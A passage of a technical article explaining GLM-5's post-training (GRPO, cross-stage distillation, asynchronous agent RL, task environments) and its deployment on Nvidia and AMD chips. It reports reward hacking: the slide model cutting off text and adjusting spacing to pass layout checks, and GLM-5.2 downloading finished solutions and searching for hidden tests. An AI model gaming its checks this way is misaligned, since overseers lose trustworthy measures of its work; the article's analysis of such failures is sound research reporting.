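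The explanation for why this worked is incomplete. Zeng and colleagues say they used torch.topk in the training engine, but even if both engines pick tokens deterministically, their scores differ slightly, so they can still choose different tokens. Recomputation may also have contributed to the problem. To save memory, training software often recomputes a layer's intermediate results for the backward pass. If the recomputation selects different tokens from the first pass, the gradient belongs to a slightly different calculation. A deterministic operator in the training engine prevents this mismatch completely.

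Zeng and colleagues publish no training curves for the different operators and no test with the indexer unfrozen. The collapse they describe was so fast that it was probably not due to chance, but the separate effect of freezing the indexer is unknown. Later work doesn't settle this question. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2*, a guide to training the successors with GRPO, includes curves from a run with 6,000-token sequences, but NVIDIA has not yet published results from long runs.

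The problem matters less in deployment, where no training update depends on two engines producing matching results. The launch commands on SGLang's *GLM-5* page use SGLang's default operator.

### Why Z.ai didn't store the selections

A more direct solution would be to record which tokens the inference engine selected and make the training engine use the same ones. Developers already do this with the router's choice of experts. *Router Replay (R2/R3)*, a page in the documentation for the SWIFT training toolkit, describes how replaying these choices removes one cause of mismatch, while weighting by a ratio such as ρ corrects for the remaining mismatch.

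The amount of data is very different for the two kinds of choices. The expert choices for one token are eight numbers in each of 75 layers. One byte is enough to identify one of 256 experts, so they take up 600 bytes. The indexers select 2,048 tokens in each of 78 layers. At four bytes per position, the size that Deng and colleagues' figures imply, that comes to

2,048 × 78 × 4 = 638,976 bytes

or about 640 KB for every token the model reads or writes. This is seven times as much as GLM-5's compressed attention cache.

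If Z.ai's batch size of 32 means 32 problems, each with 32 answers, one step has 1,024 answers. At an average of 30,000 tokens per answer, the expert choices for one step would take up 18 GB and the indexer's selections almost 20 terabytes. The inference engine would have to send all of this to the training engine at every step. Storing each selected position in 18 bits, which is enough for any position in the context window, could shrink the indexer's selections by almost half, but they would still be too large to send.

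Deng and colleagues' HyScale stores the token selections from a layer's first computation and reuses them when it recomputes the layer. This happens within a single engine, so nothing has to move between engines, and each chip needs only 64 MiB per layer for 8,192 tokens. HyScale also includes a fast deterministic operator that breaks ties by keeping the earliest tokens.

### Training for general quality

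After the reasoning round, Z.ai trained GLM-5 on agent tasks and then on general qualities. The general round had three goals. The first was basic correctness, which meant following instructions, getting facts right, and avoiding contradictions and clumsy language. Z.ai treated this as a precondition for the other two, because a polished answer with a factual error can mislead people. The second, which Z.ai calls emotional intelligence, was to respond with empathy and insight in a natural tone. The third was quality in particular tasks, such as translation, role-play or creative writing.

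No single program can score all of this, so Z.ai combined three kinds of rewards.

| Reward | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Count the words if the user asked for fewer than 100 | Precise and easy to understand | Covers only what a fixed rule can express |
| Outcome reward model | A trained network gives an answer 0.8 | Consistent scores and efficient training | Open to reward hacking |
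| Generative reward model | A language model evaluates an answer and gives it 7 out of 10 | Harder to exploit | Scores vary more |

**Reward hacking** means getting a higher score without doing the task better. For instance, if an outcome reward model has learned that good answers often have headings, the model being trained may add headings to everything, which raises its reward but doesn't improve its answers and may even make them worse.

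Variable scores cause a different problem, particularly with GRPO. Suppose all the answers in a group are equally good, but the generative reward model gives half 6.9 and half 7.1. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these scores into advantages of −1 and +1, so noise has as much influence as a real difference in quality. Larger groups don't fix this, but averaging several evaluations of each answer would help. Zeng and colleagues don't say whether general RL used the same normalisation as the reasoning round, or whether they averaged evaluations.

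Combining the rewards is sensible because a trick that exploits one may not work on another. But Zeng and colleagues don't report the weight of each reward, how they prioritized correctness, or how much reward hacking remained.

Z.ai also used answers by expert human writers as examples of good style. A model that learns only from machine-written answers tends to become wordy and formulaic, and reward models can reinforce this if they score that style highly. Human answers give training a reference for style that doesn't come from a model. It isn't clear how Z.ai used them in training. They could have served as text to imitate, as members of the groups that GRPO compares, or as references for the reward models, each with a different effect.

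### Recovering earlier skills

Each round of reinforcement learning can damage skills learned in earlier rounds, because all skills share the same parameters. An update that makes the model's letters warmer may also make it worse at geometry. If the batch contains no geometry problems, this damage doesn't lower the reward, so training doesn't correct it. The penalty that Z.ai left out of its reasoning objective would have limited such drift but also slowed learning.

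Z.ai's remedy was **on-policy cross-stage distillation**, with checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers. The model being trained, the student, receives a problem from a teacher's own training set and writes an answer. The teacher doesn't write anything. It only computes how likely it would have been to choose each of the student's tokens. The GRPO formula stays the same, except that a comparison with the teacher replaces the advantage:

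Âₜ = log(teacher's probability of token t / student's probability of token t)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is log 3 = 1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is log 0.2 = −1.61, and training makes it less likely. When the two probabilities are equal, the advantage is zero. The software treats the advantage Â as a constant when it computes the gradient, as it does with an ordinary reward.

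This rule moves the student's probabilities π towards the teacher's probabilities τ. At each position in the text, the average update over the tokens the student might choose is

Σ π log(τ/π) ∇log π = −∇KL(π ‖ τ)

Each update therefore reduces the KL divergence between the two, the same measure that Z.ai used to train the indexer.

Distillation gives much more detailed feedback than a reward for the whole answer. An answer of 5,000 tokens gets 5,000 advantages, which show where the student departs from the teacher. Because distillation doesn't require comparing several answers to the same problem, Z.ai generated one answer for each of 1,024 problems per step. This covered a wider range of problems with about the same number of answers as in the reasoning round.

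Because the student generates the text, it gets feedback on the situations it actually reaches, including its own mistakes. But the teacher can only pass on what it learned in training. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes such a teacher as "a memory of a previous training stage".

The mismatch between engines also affects this stage. Z.ai computed the teacher's probabilities in the inference engine and the student's in the training engine, so even a teacher identical to the student would produce some nonzero advantages. If the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the training engine gave it 0.05, the advantage would be log 2 ≈ 0.69, although there would be nothing to learn. Z.ai plans to compute both in the training engine.

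Zeng and colleagues don't publish scores from before and after distillation, so it is unknown how much it recovered. An alternative is to train separate specialists and combine them at the end. According to the same survey, DeepSeek-V4 combines them by distilling from several teachers instead of running a mixed round of reinforcement learning. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that neither Z.ai nor the developers who combine skills in a joint stage have compared the two approaches with equal amounts of training.

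It's also unclear which skills Z.ai tried to recover. Zeng and colleagues list fine-tuning, reasoning RL and general RL as the sources of those skills, but not the RL round for agent tasks. The omission may be an oversight, since they also write that the final checkpoints of the preceding stages served as teachers. If they did leave out the agent checkpoint, GLM-5 had to retain its agent skills through both general RL and distillation without a teacher for them. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) treats the loss of such skills as a separate problem. Its method chooses among past checkpoints based on what the student has forgotten, and trains only on problems where the student failed and the older model does better.

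## Reinforcement learning on long agent tasks

The second round of reinforcement learning trained GLM-5 on agent tasks, which can take hundreds of steps. One attempt at a task, called a rollout, may take two minutes if a bug is obvious or two hours if the model has to rebuild a large program several times.

These differences make synchronous training wasteful, because the chips generate a batch of attempts and update the model only after the last one finishes. Suppose four machines each run one attempt, and the attempts take 5, 10, 15 and 90 minutes. The machines do 120 minutes of work in total, but the batch occupies them for 4 × 90 = 360 minutes, so they are idle two thirds of the time.

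Adding chips only partly speeds up generation, because each step of an attempt depends on the one before. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on faster generation for agent training, describes an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter model learned to fix software bugs. Generating the attempts took 81.8% of the total time, even though generation had four times as many chips as the model updates.

Stopping once most attempts have finished and discarding the rest is simple, but it would shift training towards tasks that finish quickly. It would also lose the longest attempts, which *DORA* (2026), a paper on another training system, argues contain the most valuable reasoning. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) describes a compromise in which training moves on when 95% of the tasks are complete, while a separate process finishes the others for use in a later update.

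### Generating and training at the same time

Z.ai removed the waiting altogether with an asynchronous loop, which the technical report *GLM-5* describes:

1. The inference engine generates attempts continuously on its own chips.
2. When enough attempts have finished, the system sends them as a batch to the training engine, which runs on other chips.
3. The training engine updates the parameters while generation continues.
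4. After a fixed number of updates, the training engine sends the new weights to the inference engine, which uses them from then on, including for attempts already under way.

Z.ai also resets the optimizer each time the inference engine gets new weights. Zeng and colleagues reason that new weights change the problem the optimizer is solving, so its running average of earlier gradients no longer fits. But that average also smooths out noise, and it has to build up again after each reset. They don't report how often the weights change or how training went without the reset.

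For each task, the model makes several attempts, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, much as GRPO does in the reasoning round. The published formula leaves out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, whereas GRPO would give it 2.65. Rare successes therefore have less influence than in the reasoning round. Training adjusts only the probabilities of tokens the model wrote, not those of text from the environment, such as error messages.

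A software task needs a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) and a set of tests, while a search task needs web access and a reference answer. Z.ai therefore runs each type of task as a separate service with its own code for attempts and rewards. A central program, the Multi-Task Rollout Orchestrator, starts the attempts, controls the share of each task type and converts all records into one format. It handles more than 1,000 attempts at once.

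### What slime supplies

slime, Z.ai's open-source training software, connects two existing programs. Megatron updates the model, SGLang generates the attempts, and a data buffer passes prompts and results between them, according to THUDM's *slime Documentation*. THUDM is the name under which the Tsinghua group behind GLM publishes code.

The inference engine accepts requests over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use, so an existing coding agent can connect to slime as it would to a commercial AI service. Developers therefore don't have to rebuild the agent inside the training program.

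Several features shorten the slowest attempts. Generating in FP8 and drafting tokens with MTP both reduce the time per token. slime also runs prefill and decode on separate chips. Otherwise, prefill for a 50,000-token log from one attempt could delay every other attempt that is generating text on the same chips.

Z.ai sends all requests from one attempt at a task to the same group of chips, so that the KV cache from earlier turns is already there. Suppose an attempt has 50 turns and each adds 2,000 tokens. With the cache, the chips process 100,000 tokens. If every turn went to chips without the cache, they would have to process 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens.

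With so many machines, some will fail during a run. slime detects this with heartbeats, regular requests that a healthy server has to answer. By default, it sends one every 10 seconds and stops a server that doesn't answer within 5 seconds, according to THUDM's *Fault Tolerance*. It restarts the server with current weights after the round. In GLM-5's training, the router sent retried requests to healthy servers in the meantime.

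Much of this system is older than GLM-5, although Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5*, calls slime "novel". LMSYS's *slime*, a July 2025 blog post from the organisation behind SGLang, introduced the software with asynchronous training and the HTTP interface. GLM-4.5's agent training already used separate chips for generation and updates, FP8 generation, isolated containers for tasks and a shared pool of results. For GLM-5, Z.ai mainly added ways to keep asynchronous training stable.

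### Recording the exact tokens

Converting between tokens and text can introduce errors into training. Many agent programs return an attempt as plain text, which the training software then splits into tokens again, and these may differ from the tokens the model generated. For example, the model might have written the variable name "rowcount" as two tokens, "row" and "count", while the tokenizer turns it into one. Training would then adjust the probability of a token the model never chose, and the recorded probabilities would no longer match the tokens.

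Z.ai uses a gateway between the agent programs and the inference engine to record the ID of each token as the model generates it. The training engine uses these IDs directly instead of re-tokenizing the text. Zeng and colleagues call this method token-in-token-out and describe it as critical for asynchronous training, although they do not compare it with re-tokenization.

The reasoning for this method is convincing even without that test, and it adds little overhead. vLLM's *Agentic RL Training Roadmap*, a guide to a similar framework called vime, also tells developers to keep the sampled token IDs and exclude tool output from the loss.

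### The two-sided importance ratio

The model has usually changed by the time an attempt reaches the training engine. The attempt is then off-policy, meaning the current model might not have written the same text. Training needs to correct for this difference, or it may keep shifting probabilities that have already shifted a lot.

In the reasoning round, Z.ai used two ratios, one for changes in the model since generation and one for disagreement between the two engines. The first requires the old model's probabilities as computed by the training engine. Computing them is impractical for long agent tasks because several versions of the model may have contributed to one attempt. If versions 10 to 14 each generated a part, Z.ai would have to keep five copies of the model.

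Multiplying the two ratios cancels out the old model's probability in the training engine:

(current / old) × (old / recorded) = current / recorded

Z.ai therefore uses a single ratio r, with the probability that the inference engine recorded when it generated the token:

r = current probability / recorded probability

f(r) = r if 1 − εₗ < r < 1 + εₕ, and 0 otherwise

objective = average of f(r) × Â × log(current probability)

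Here Â is the advantage, and εₗ and εₕ set the lower and upper limits on the ratio. The method excludes any token whose ratio falls outside these limits. IcePop similarly excludes tokens for which the engines' results differ too much.

Zeng and colleagues don't publish the limits they used for GLM-5. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the same formula on a smaller model and sets εₗ = 0.8 and εₕ = 3 for coding, which allows ratios from 0.2 to 4. The table applies these limits to three tokens and compares them with ordinary clipping at 0.8 and 1.28, the limits from GLM-5's reasoning round. The last four rows show how strongly training pushes each token's log-probability up or down when f(r) is treated as a fixed weight. In this example, one in four attempts succeeded, so the advantage is 0.75 for a success and −0.25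 for a failure.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded probability | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Current probability | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| r | 1.25 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Successful attempt, ordinary clipping | +0.94 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Successful attempt, two-sided limits | +0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed attempt, ordinary clipping | −0.31 | −1.25 | 0 |
| Failed attempt, two-sided limits | −0.31 | 0 | 0 |

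Token B shows the main advantage of the two-sided limits. Ordinary clipping doesn't limit the ratio when a token has become more likely and the attempt failed, so token B gets a push of −1.25, four times as strong as token A's. A ratio of 50 would multiply that push by ten. The two-sided limits remove such tokens, a few of which can otherwise dominate an update.

The correction is still approximate because it treats each token separately, although the current model might never have reached the same point in the attempt. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the earlier tokens, but such products quickly become unusable. If 10,000 tokens each had a ratio of 1.001, their product would be about 22,000. Zeng and colleagues accept some bias in return for stable training, which is a reasonable choice for attempts of this length.

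### Stale attempts and crashed sandboxes

Z.ai discards attempts that are too old. The system records which model versions wrote each attempt and drops it if

current version − oldest version in the attempt > τ

With a limit of τ = 4, for example, an attempt that began under version 10 could be used up to version 14. Zeng and colleagues don't give the actual limit or the share of attempts they dropped. A strict limit would cause the same problem as the shortcuts in synchronous training, because the oldest attempts are usually the longest.

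Other groups' results suggest that moderate delays are manageable. In the Context-Folding experiments, training with up to five steps of delay performed no worse than training on fresh attempts. *Part II* (2025), which presents the training system ROLL Flash, also limits the version gap to keep training stable.

A sandbox can crash for reasons unrelated to the model, such as its server running out of disk space. Giving the failed attempt a reward of zero would discourage good steps, so Z.ai records why each attempt failed and excludes failures caused by environment crashes.

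This can leave a group incomplete. If more than half of its attempts are valid, Z.ai repeats some of them to fill the gaps. Otherwise, it drops the whole group. In a group of eight with two crashes, two of the six valid attempts might count twice. With four crashes, the group would be dropped.

The rule depends on identifying the cause of a failure correctly. A model can crash a sandbox itself, for instance by starting a program that fills the memory. If the system recorded this as an environment failure, training would never discourage it. Zeng and colleagues don't explain how they separated the two cases.

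### Later tests and the move away from groups

Zeng and colleagues publish no ablations for these methods, so the best test of the two-sided ratio is a later study by Hou and colleagues, who trained the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with a Python tool and on software tasks. The study isn't fully independent, because both lead authors did the work while interning at Z.ai.

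| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | IMO-AnswerBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 55.8 | – |
| GRPO with the two-sided ratio | 93.5 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 27.0 |
| Single attempts with a critic | 97.3 | 74.8 | 74.0 | 29.8 |

The first three tests are mathematics competitions. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 training steps, so its row shows the scores from just before the collapse. Part of the 9-to-16-point gain from the two-sided ratio therefore comes from being able to train for longer, a benefit that matches what Zeng and colleagues say about stability.

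The last row shows a new method, Single-rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO). Grouping attempts works poorly with asynchronous training because a finished attempt must wait for the slowest in its group and becomes more outdated in the meantime. SAO makes one attempt per task and uses it for training as soon as it finishes.

SAO has no group average to compare rewards against, so it trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. If the critic predicts 0.3 and the attempt succeeds with a reward of 1, the advantage, or how much better the reward is than expected, is roughly 0.7. The full calculation compares predictions from token to token and skips text from the environment, which the model didn't write.

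A critic takes up about as much memory as the model itself, and a bad one makes the advantage estimates unreliable. Hou and colleagues froze their critic's attention layers and updated the critic twice for each update of the model. Updating it only once lowered the BeyondAIME score from 74.8 to 69.8. Replacing the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for the same problem lowered the score to 55.3.

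SAO's lead over GRPO with the two-sided ratio is fairly small on software tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it is 2.8 points, or 14 of 500 problems, which could be partly chance. The consistent lead on the mathematics tests is better evidence of SAO's advantage. Hou and colleagues caution that results from one 30-billion-parameter model may not apply to smaller models or to short tasks with frequent rewards.

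Z.ai used SAO in GLM-5.2's agent training, according to Hou and colleagues. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* confirms that Z.ai replaced group comparisons with a critic for that model. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai kept SAO and also split the records of long attempts into compacted segments, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, Z.ai reported that reinforcement learning for GLM-5.3 ran more than 2.3 times as fast after system improvements, and that the log-probabilities of the two engines agreed to about one part in ten million. With such close agreement, the importance ratio would need to correct for little besides the age of an attempt.

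It is unclear whether a critic is necessary. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) also used one attempt per task but compared its reward with the batch average. Training the same 30-billion-parameter model remained stable for 1,450 updates with weights eight versions old. This method avoids the overhead of a critic, and a direct comparison with SAO on the same agent tasks would be valuable.

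### Software and terminal tasks with automatic checks

Reinforcement learning also needs tasks whose results a program can check. Zeng and colleagues built more than 10,000 environments for such tasks from real bug reports and code changes in thousands of software repositories. The environments cover nine programming languages: Python, Java, Go, C, C++, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP and Ruby.

The difficult part is getting an old version of someone else's program to run. Z.ai based its pipeline on RepoLaunch, a system that works out what other software a repository needs, installs it and finds the commands that run the tests. A language model then writes a small program to read the test results, because their format varies by programming language.

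The pipeline sorts the tests into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass after the real programmer's change, while pass-to-pass tests pass before and after it. If a program crashes on empty files, a fail-to-pass test might open an empty file, and the pass-to-pass tests would check that ordinary files still work. Together they reward a fix that solves the problem without breaking anything else.

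A correct solution can still fail the tests, for example if they call a function by a name that isn't in the bug report. To prevent this, Z.ai added any such requirements to the task descriptions. There are far fewer environments than the 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests used in mid-training because each environment needs working tests, whereas the model only had to read the pairs.

Z.ai created thousands more tasks for the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. A language model expanded a set of real tasks into many drafts. One agent turned each draft into a task description, a container and a test script, and a second checked these for unclear instructions, faulty tests and shortcuts. More than 90% of the containers could be built correctly.

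Z.ai made other terminal tasks from web pages about programming. An agent wrote a task based on a page and revised it until it passed a validation script. This scales well, but the same agent wrote both the task and the test, so a misunderstanding of the page could end up in both. The validation script can show that a task runs, but not that its expected answer is right.

The environments for later models are larger. SiliconANGLE reports that agents built GLM-5.3's sandboxes to resemble real software projects, and that some exercises took days to complete. A separate judge agent checked beforehand that each exercise had a solution.

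### Search questions from two million pages

For search tasks, Z.ai needed questions that no single web page answers. It collected more than two million pages that an early search agent had visited, then used a language model to build a graph of the people, places and organisations in them and the relations between them. For example, a bridge might be linked to its engineer, the engineer to a university and the university to a town.

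Z.ai started from less common entries, followed several links and turned each chain into a question. For example, a question might ask in which town the designer of a certain bridge went to university, without naming the bridge or the designer. To answer it, the model has to find each link in turn.

A filter with three stages then removed easy and faulty questions:

1. A model without search tools tried each question eight times. Z.ai dropped the question if even one answer was right.
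2. An early search agent tried the remaining questions, and Z.ai dropped those it could solve in a few steps.
3. A verification agent checked both the official answer and the other answers the search agent had found. Z.ai rejected questions with several valid answers, contradictory evidence or a wrong official answer.

The eight attempts make the first stage strict. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing the answer on each attempt, the question has a 43% chance of remaining (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). At 30%, that chance falls to 6%. The stage therefore removes most questions that a model can answer from memory, because they would give it no practice in searching.

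The third stage matters because difficulty filters also tend to keep broken questions. If a question's official answer is wrong, correct answers are marked wrong and the question looks extremely hard. Zeng and colleagues don't report how many questions each stage removed or how often people agreed with the verification agent.

### Reward hacking in slide generation

Z.ai also trained a specialised model to make presentation slides in HTML, using rewards at three levels. The first checked the code, including colours, fonts and spacing, and checked for invented or repeated images. The second rendered each slide and measured the size and position of its elements. The third checked the finished image for problems such as large empty areas.

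In a typical case of reward hacking, the model learned to satisfy the second level without making better slides. Sometimes it cut off text that was too long, so the measured box fit on the slide but readers couldn't see the end of the text. Other times it manipulated the spacing until the measurements were acceptable.

Z.ai changed the renderer to close these loopholes. It then used the same rewards to select good slides for further fine-tuning, and masked defective pages so it could keep the rest of a presentation.

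Zeng and colleagues report that the share of pages with the correct 16:9 format rose from 40% to 92%, and that far fewer pages had content running over the edge. These results show that the model learned the layout rules, but they are weaker evidence that the reward hacking stopped, because a slide can have the right format and still hide half its text.

Human judgements are more informative on that point. Evaluators preferred GLM-5's slides to GLM-4.5's in 67.5% of cases overall, and in 60% for content, 57.5% for layout and 65% for appearance. All four figures are multiples of 2.5%, so they may come from as few as 40 comparisons, in which case the layout result could easily be chance. GLM-5 also differs from GLM-4.5 in many other ways, so the preference can't be attributed to the slide training alone.

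GLM-5.2 engaged in reward hacking more often than its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*. It downloaded finished solutions from GitHub and searched the file system for hidden tests. Z.ai added a filter that uses fixed rules to flag suspicious commands and a language model to judge their purpose. The system blocks commands judged to be cheating and returns a dummy result so the attempt can continue.

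### Managing the context on BrowseComp

A search agent can collect hundreds of pages of text, most of them useless. Zeng and colleagues observed that GLM-5's accuracy falls substantially in very long contexts, such as those beyond 100,000 tokens. So although the model accepts up to 200,000 tokens, it works less well in the upper half of that range, at least on search tasks.

They therefore tested ways of shortening the context on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. These methods change only the text the model receives, so they need no further training.

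| Method | What stays in the context | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 55.3 |
| Keep-recent | All reasoning and actions, but tool results only from the last five rounds | 62.0 |
| Keep-recent with discard-all | As above, but the tool history is cleared and the search restarts once the context exceeds 32,000 tokens | 75.9 |

Keep-recent replaces each older result with a short note. If the agent opened a page ten rounds ago, the context still includes the fact that it did so and what it concluded, but not the page itself. Values other than five gave the same results.

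Z.ai tried several limits and got the best result with 32,000 tokens, less than a sixth of the available window. If it used BrowseComp questions to choose the limit, the score of 75.9 is slightly inflated. Clearing the context also lets the agent take more steps, so part of the gain comes from additional computation.

Z.ai's documents are inconsistent about the last row. The main description in the technical report attributes the score of 75.9 to the two methods combined. The report's evaluation details and the model card, *GLM-5*, say that Z.ai used discard-all, the same strategy as for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They mention keep-recent only for the score of 62.0. This affects how fair the comparison with those models is, because if GLM-5 used both methods, some of its lead may come from better context management.

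Developers who build a search agent with GLM-5 need a similar system to get similar results. If the agent keeps the full history in its context, its expected score is closer to 55 than to 76.

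## Running GLM-5 on Nvidia and AMD hardware

Anyone may download GLM-5, but running it takes far more memory than an ordinary computer has. SemiAnalysis counted 753.9 billion parameters in the checkpoint, which take up 1,508 GB at 16 bits each. Z.ai also publishes an FP8 version, which takes up about 754 GB at one byte per parameter. *SGLang AMD Cookbook* (2026) lists that version at 705 GB on disk. This figure is probably in GiB (a unit 7% larger than the gigabyte), which would make it 757 GB. The extra 3 GB would be scaling factors and parts stored at higher precision.

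### How many chips it takes

Nvidia and AMD data-centre chips usually come in servers of eight. The table compares the memory of these servers with the number of chips SGLang's *GLM-5* page recommends for each version.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Memory of eight | Chips for 8-bit weights | Chips for 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 640 GB | 16 | 32 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 1,128 GB | 8 | 16 |
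| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 1,440 GB | 8 | 16 |
| AMD MI300X | 192 GB | 1,536 GB | – | 8 |
| AMD MI325X | 256 GB | 2,048 GB | – | 8 |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 2,304 GB | – | 8 |

Eight H100s can't hold the 8-bit weights. Ten could, but the software has to divide GLM-5's 64 attention heads evenly among the chips, so the next practical number is 16. The 16-bit weights take up 1,508 GB, more than the 1,280 GB on 16 H100s. Eight B200s also fall just short, so they need a second server. The chips also need memory for the KV cache and temporary results. Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions of open models, recommends at least 860 GB for the 8-bit version on its *GLM-5* page.

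Two published set-ups don't fit some of the hardware they seem to cover. The launch commands in Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5*, load the 16-bit weights on eight chips, which fails on H200s and B200s. Eight of those chips can run the FP8 version instead. SGLang's AMD command limits weights and cache to 80% of the memory, or about 1,230 GB on eight MI300Xs, which is too little for the 16-bit weights. The accuracy test on the same page covers only the MI325X and newer chips.

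### Checking the cache against a measurement

The cloud provider Vultr loaded the 8-bit version on eight B200s with vLLM. The weights took up 89.43 GiB per chip, which left 64.49 GiB for the cache, enough for 691,392 tokens at 100,154 bytes per token.

The model's dimensions predict almost exactly this number. Each layer stores 576 numbers of compressed attention data at two bytes each, plus the indexer's key of 128 numbers at one byte each. Adding four bytes for a scaling factor, an assumption that fits the usual way of storing 8-bit keys, gives

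78 × (576 × 2 + 128 + 4) = 100,152 bytes

The MTP layer would have added another 1,284 bytes, so Vultr probably ran the model without it.

The server can hold 3.4 conversations at the full context length of 202,752 tokens, which in practice means three users. It could hold 34 conversations of 20,000 tokens each. An H200 has 39 GB less memory than a B200, so eight H200s would have room for only about 320,000 tokens, or one and a half full-length conversations. Storing the compressed attention data at 8 bits would nearly double these capacities.

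AMD's larger chips leave more room for tokens. According to vLLM's *GLM-5* page, eight MI325Xs can hold 1,292,544 tokens alongside the 8-bit weights, enough for 6.4 full-length conversations. Eight MI350Xs can hold 1,587,312 tokens, enough for 7.8.

### Choices in serving

**Tensor parallelism** splits every weight matrix among the chips, so they all work on each token together. This gives a single user the fastest answers, but the chips have to combine their results twice in every layer. It also puts a full copy of MLA's cache on every chip, so the eight B200s in Vultr's test set aside 516 GiB for eight copies of the same 64.49 GiB cache.

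Data-parallel attention avoids this by keeping separate conversations on each chip, but every chip then needs a complete copy of the attention weights, which takes about 12 GB more per chip at 8 bits. Eight B200s could then hold roughly 4.6 million tokens, enough for two full-length conversations on each chip, or 16 in total instead of three. SGLang recommends this option for many simultaneous users and advises against it for a few users who need fast replies.

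Expert parallelism becomes more useful as the number of chips grows. NVIDIA describes a set-up with 20 GB200 chips, four of which only process prompts. The other 16 generate text, and each holds 16 of a layer's 256 experts. With 512 simultaneous requests of about 1,000 input and 8,000 output tokens, the system generated about 16,800 tokens per second, or about 33 per request.

Separating prefill from decode keeps long prompts from holding up answers already under way, which helps users as well as slime's rollouts. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026), which describes serving GLM-5.2 on 24 B300 chips, points out that when prefill and decode share chips, the delay between tokens depends on the lengths of incoming prompts, which the operator can't control. With separate chips, the delay depends only on how many answers the system generates at once, but the system has to send each prompt's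 cache from the prefill chips to the decode chips.

MTP helps most when there are few users. Z.ai's commands set it to draft three tokens at a time. The table shows how this changed the speed of the 8-bit version on eight B200s in tests by SemiAnalysis (2026), which used about 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens.

| Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second per user, without MTP | With MTP | Gain |
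|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54 | 101 | 86% |
| 32 | 27 | 38 | 39% |
| 256 | 10.7 | 11.9 | 11% |

On four MI355Xs with 128 simultaneous requests, MTP lowered the number of tokens processed per chip by 8%. At that load, checking rejected drafts takes more time than MTP saves.

Accept lengths vary a lot between tests. With three drafted tokens, the maximum is four. SGLang measured about 3.5 on H200s, while vLLM's page lists 2.74 and 2.95 for short texts on AMD chips. The lower values are probably a better guide for ordinary use, because SGLang used random prompts and the model's answers to those may be unusually easy to predict.

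SGLang can also use the IndexCache method described earlier to skip some of the indexers. Its recommended pattern for the 8-bit GLM-5 keeps 40 of the 78 indexers. SGLang reports only a small loss of accuracy but advises leaving them all on for rigorous evaluations.

### Software, and what works on AMD chips

Z.ai's model card lists five programs that can run GLM-5:

- vLLM (version 0.19.0 or later) and SGLang (0.5.10 or later) are the main choices for serving many users. vLLM's own page now asks for version 0.24.0, because the recommended command uses a newer component for separating the model's reasoning from its answer.
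- KTransformers (0.5.3 or later) divides the work between a graphics chip and the computer's main processor. KTransformers announced support on 12 February 2026, a day after the release.
- Transformers is Hugging Face's general library. The card gives the version as 0.5.4, evidently a slip for 5.4, which is the version vLLM requires.
- xLLM (0.8.0 or later) appears in the card mainly as an option for Huawei's Ascend chips.

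NVIDIA's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, also runs GLM-5 on the company's Blackwell chips, such as the B200. According to NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide for GLM-5 on TensorRT LLM*, the program reuses the code for DeepSeek-V3.2, which has the same architecture.

AMD support started out narrower and improved quickly, so the date of any statement about it matters.

| Date | Source | What worked on AMD chips |
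|---|---|---|
| Software of 19 February 2026 | SGLang's *GLM-5* page, early version | 16-bit weights on eight chips, without MTP |
| March 2026 | *SGLang AMD Cookbook* | 8-bit weights on eight MI355Xs |
| 20 May 2026 | SemiAnalysis | 8-bit weights with MTP on four or eight MI355Xs |
| Undated, for vLLM 0.32.0 or later | vLLM's *GLM-5* page | 8-bit weights with MTP on eight MI325Xs or MI350Xs |

SGLang's current page lists no 8-bit set-up for AMD and rules out MTP there, but SemiAnalysis has run both together using SGLang, so the page is out of date on these points. In May, SemiAnalysis listed three remaining gaps on the MI355X: separate prefill and decode, expert parallelism across many chips, and 4-bit weights combined with MTP at the level of the 8-bit set-up. AMD had probably closed the first gap by early July, since SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on MI355X* includes tests with MoRI SGLang,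 which SemiAnalysis classes as a system with separate prefill and decode.

### Independent measurements of speed and cost

The best independent figures come from InferenceX, a benchmark in which SemiAnalysis repeatedly tests models on different chips. Serving each user faster reduces a system's total output, so costs are only comparable at the same speed per user. The table gives the cost per million tokens from SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5* (2026). The measurements date from 25 May 2026 or earlier and used 8,192 input tokens, 1,024 output tokens, SGLang and MTP. NVFP4 is Nvidia's 4-bit format.

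| Tokens per second per user | H200, FP8 | B200, FP8 | B200, NVFP4 |
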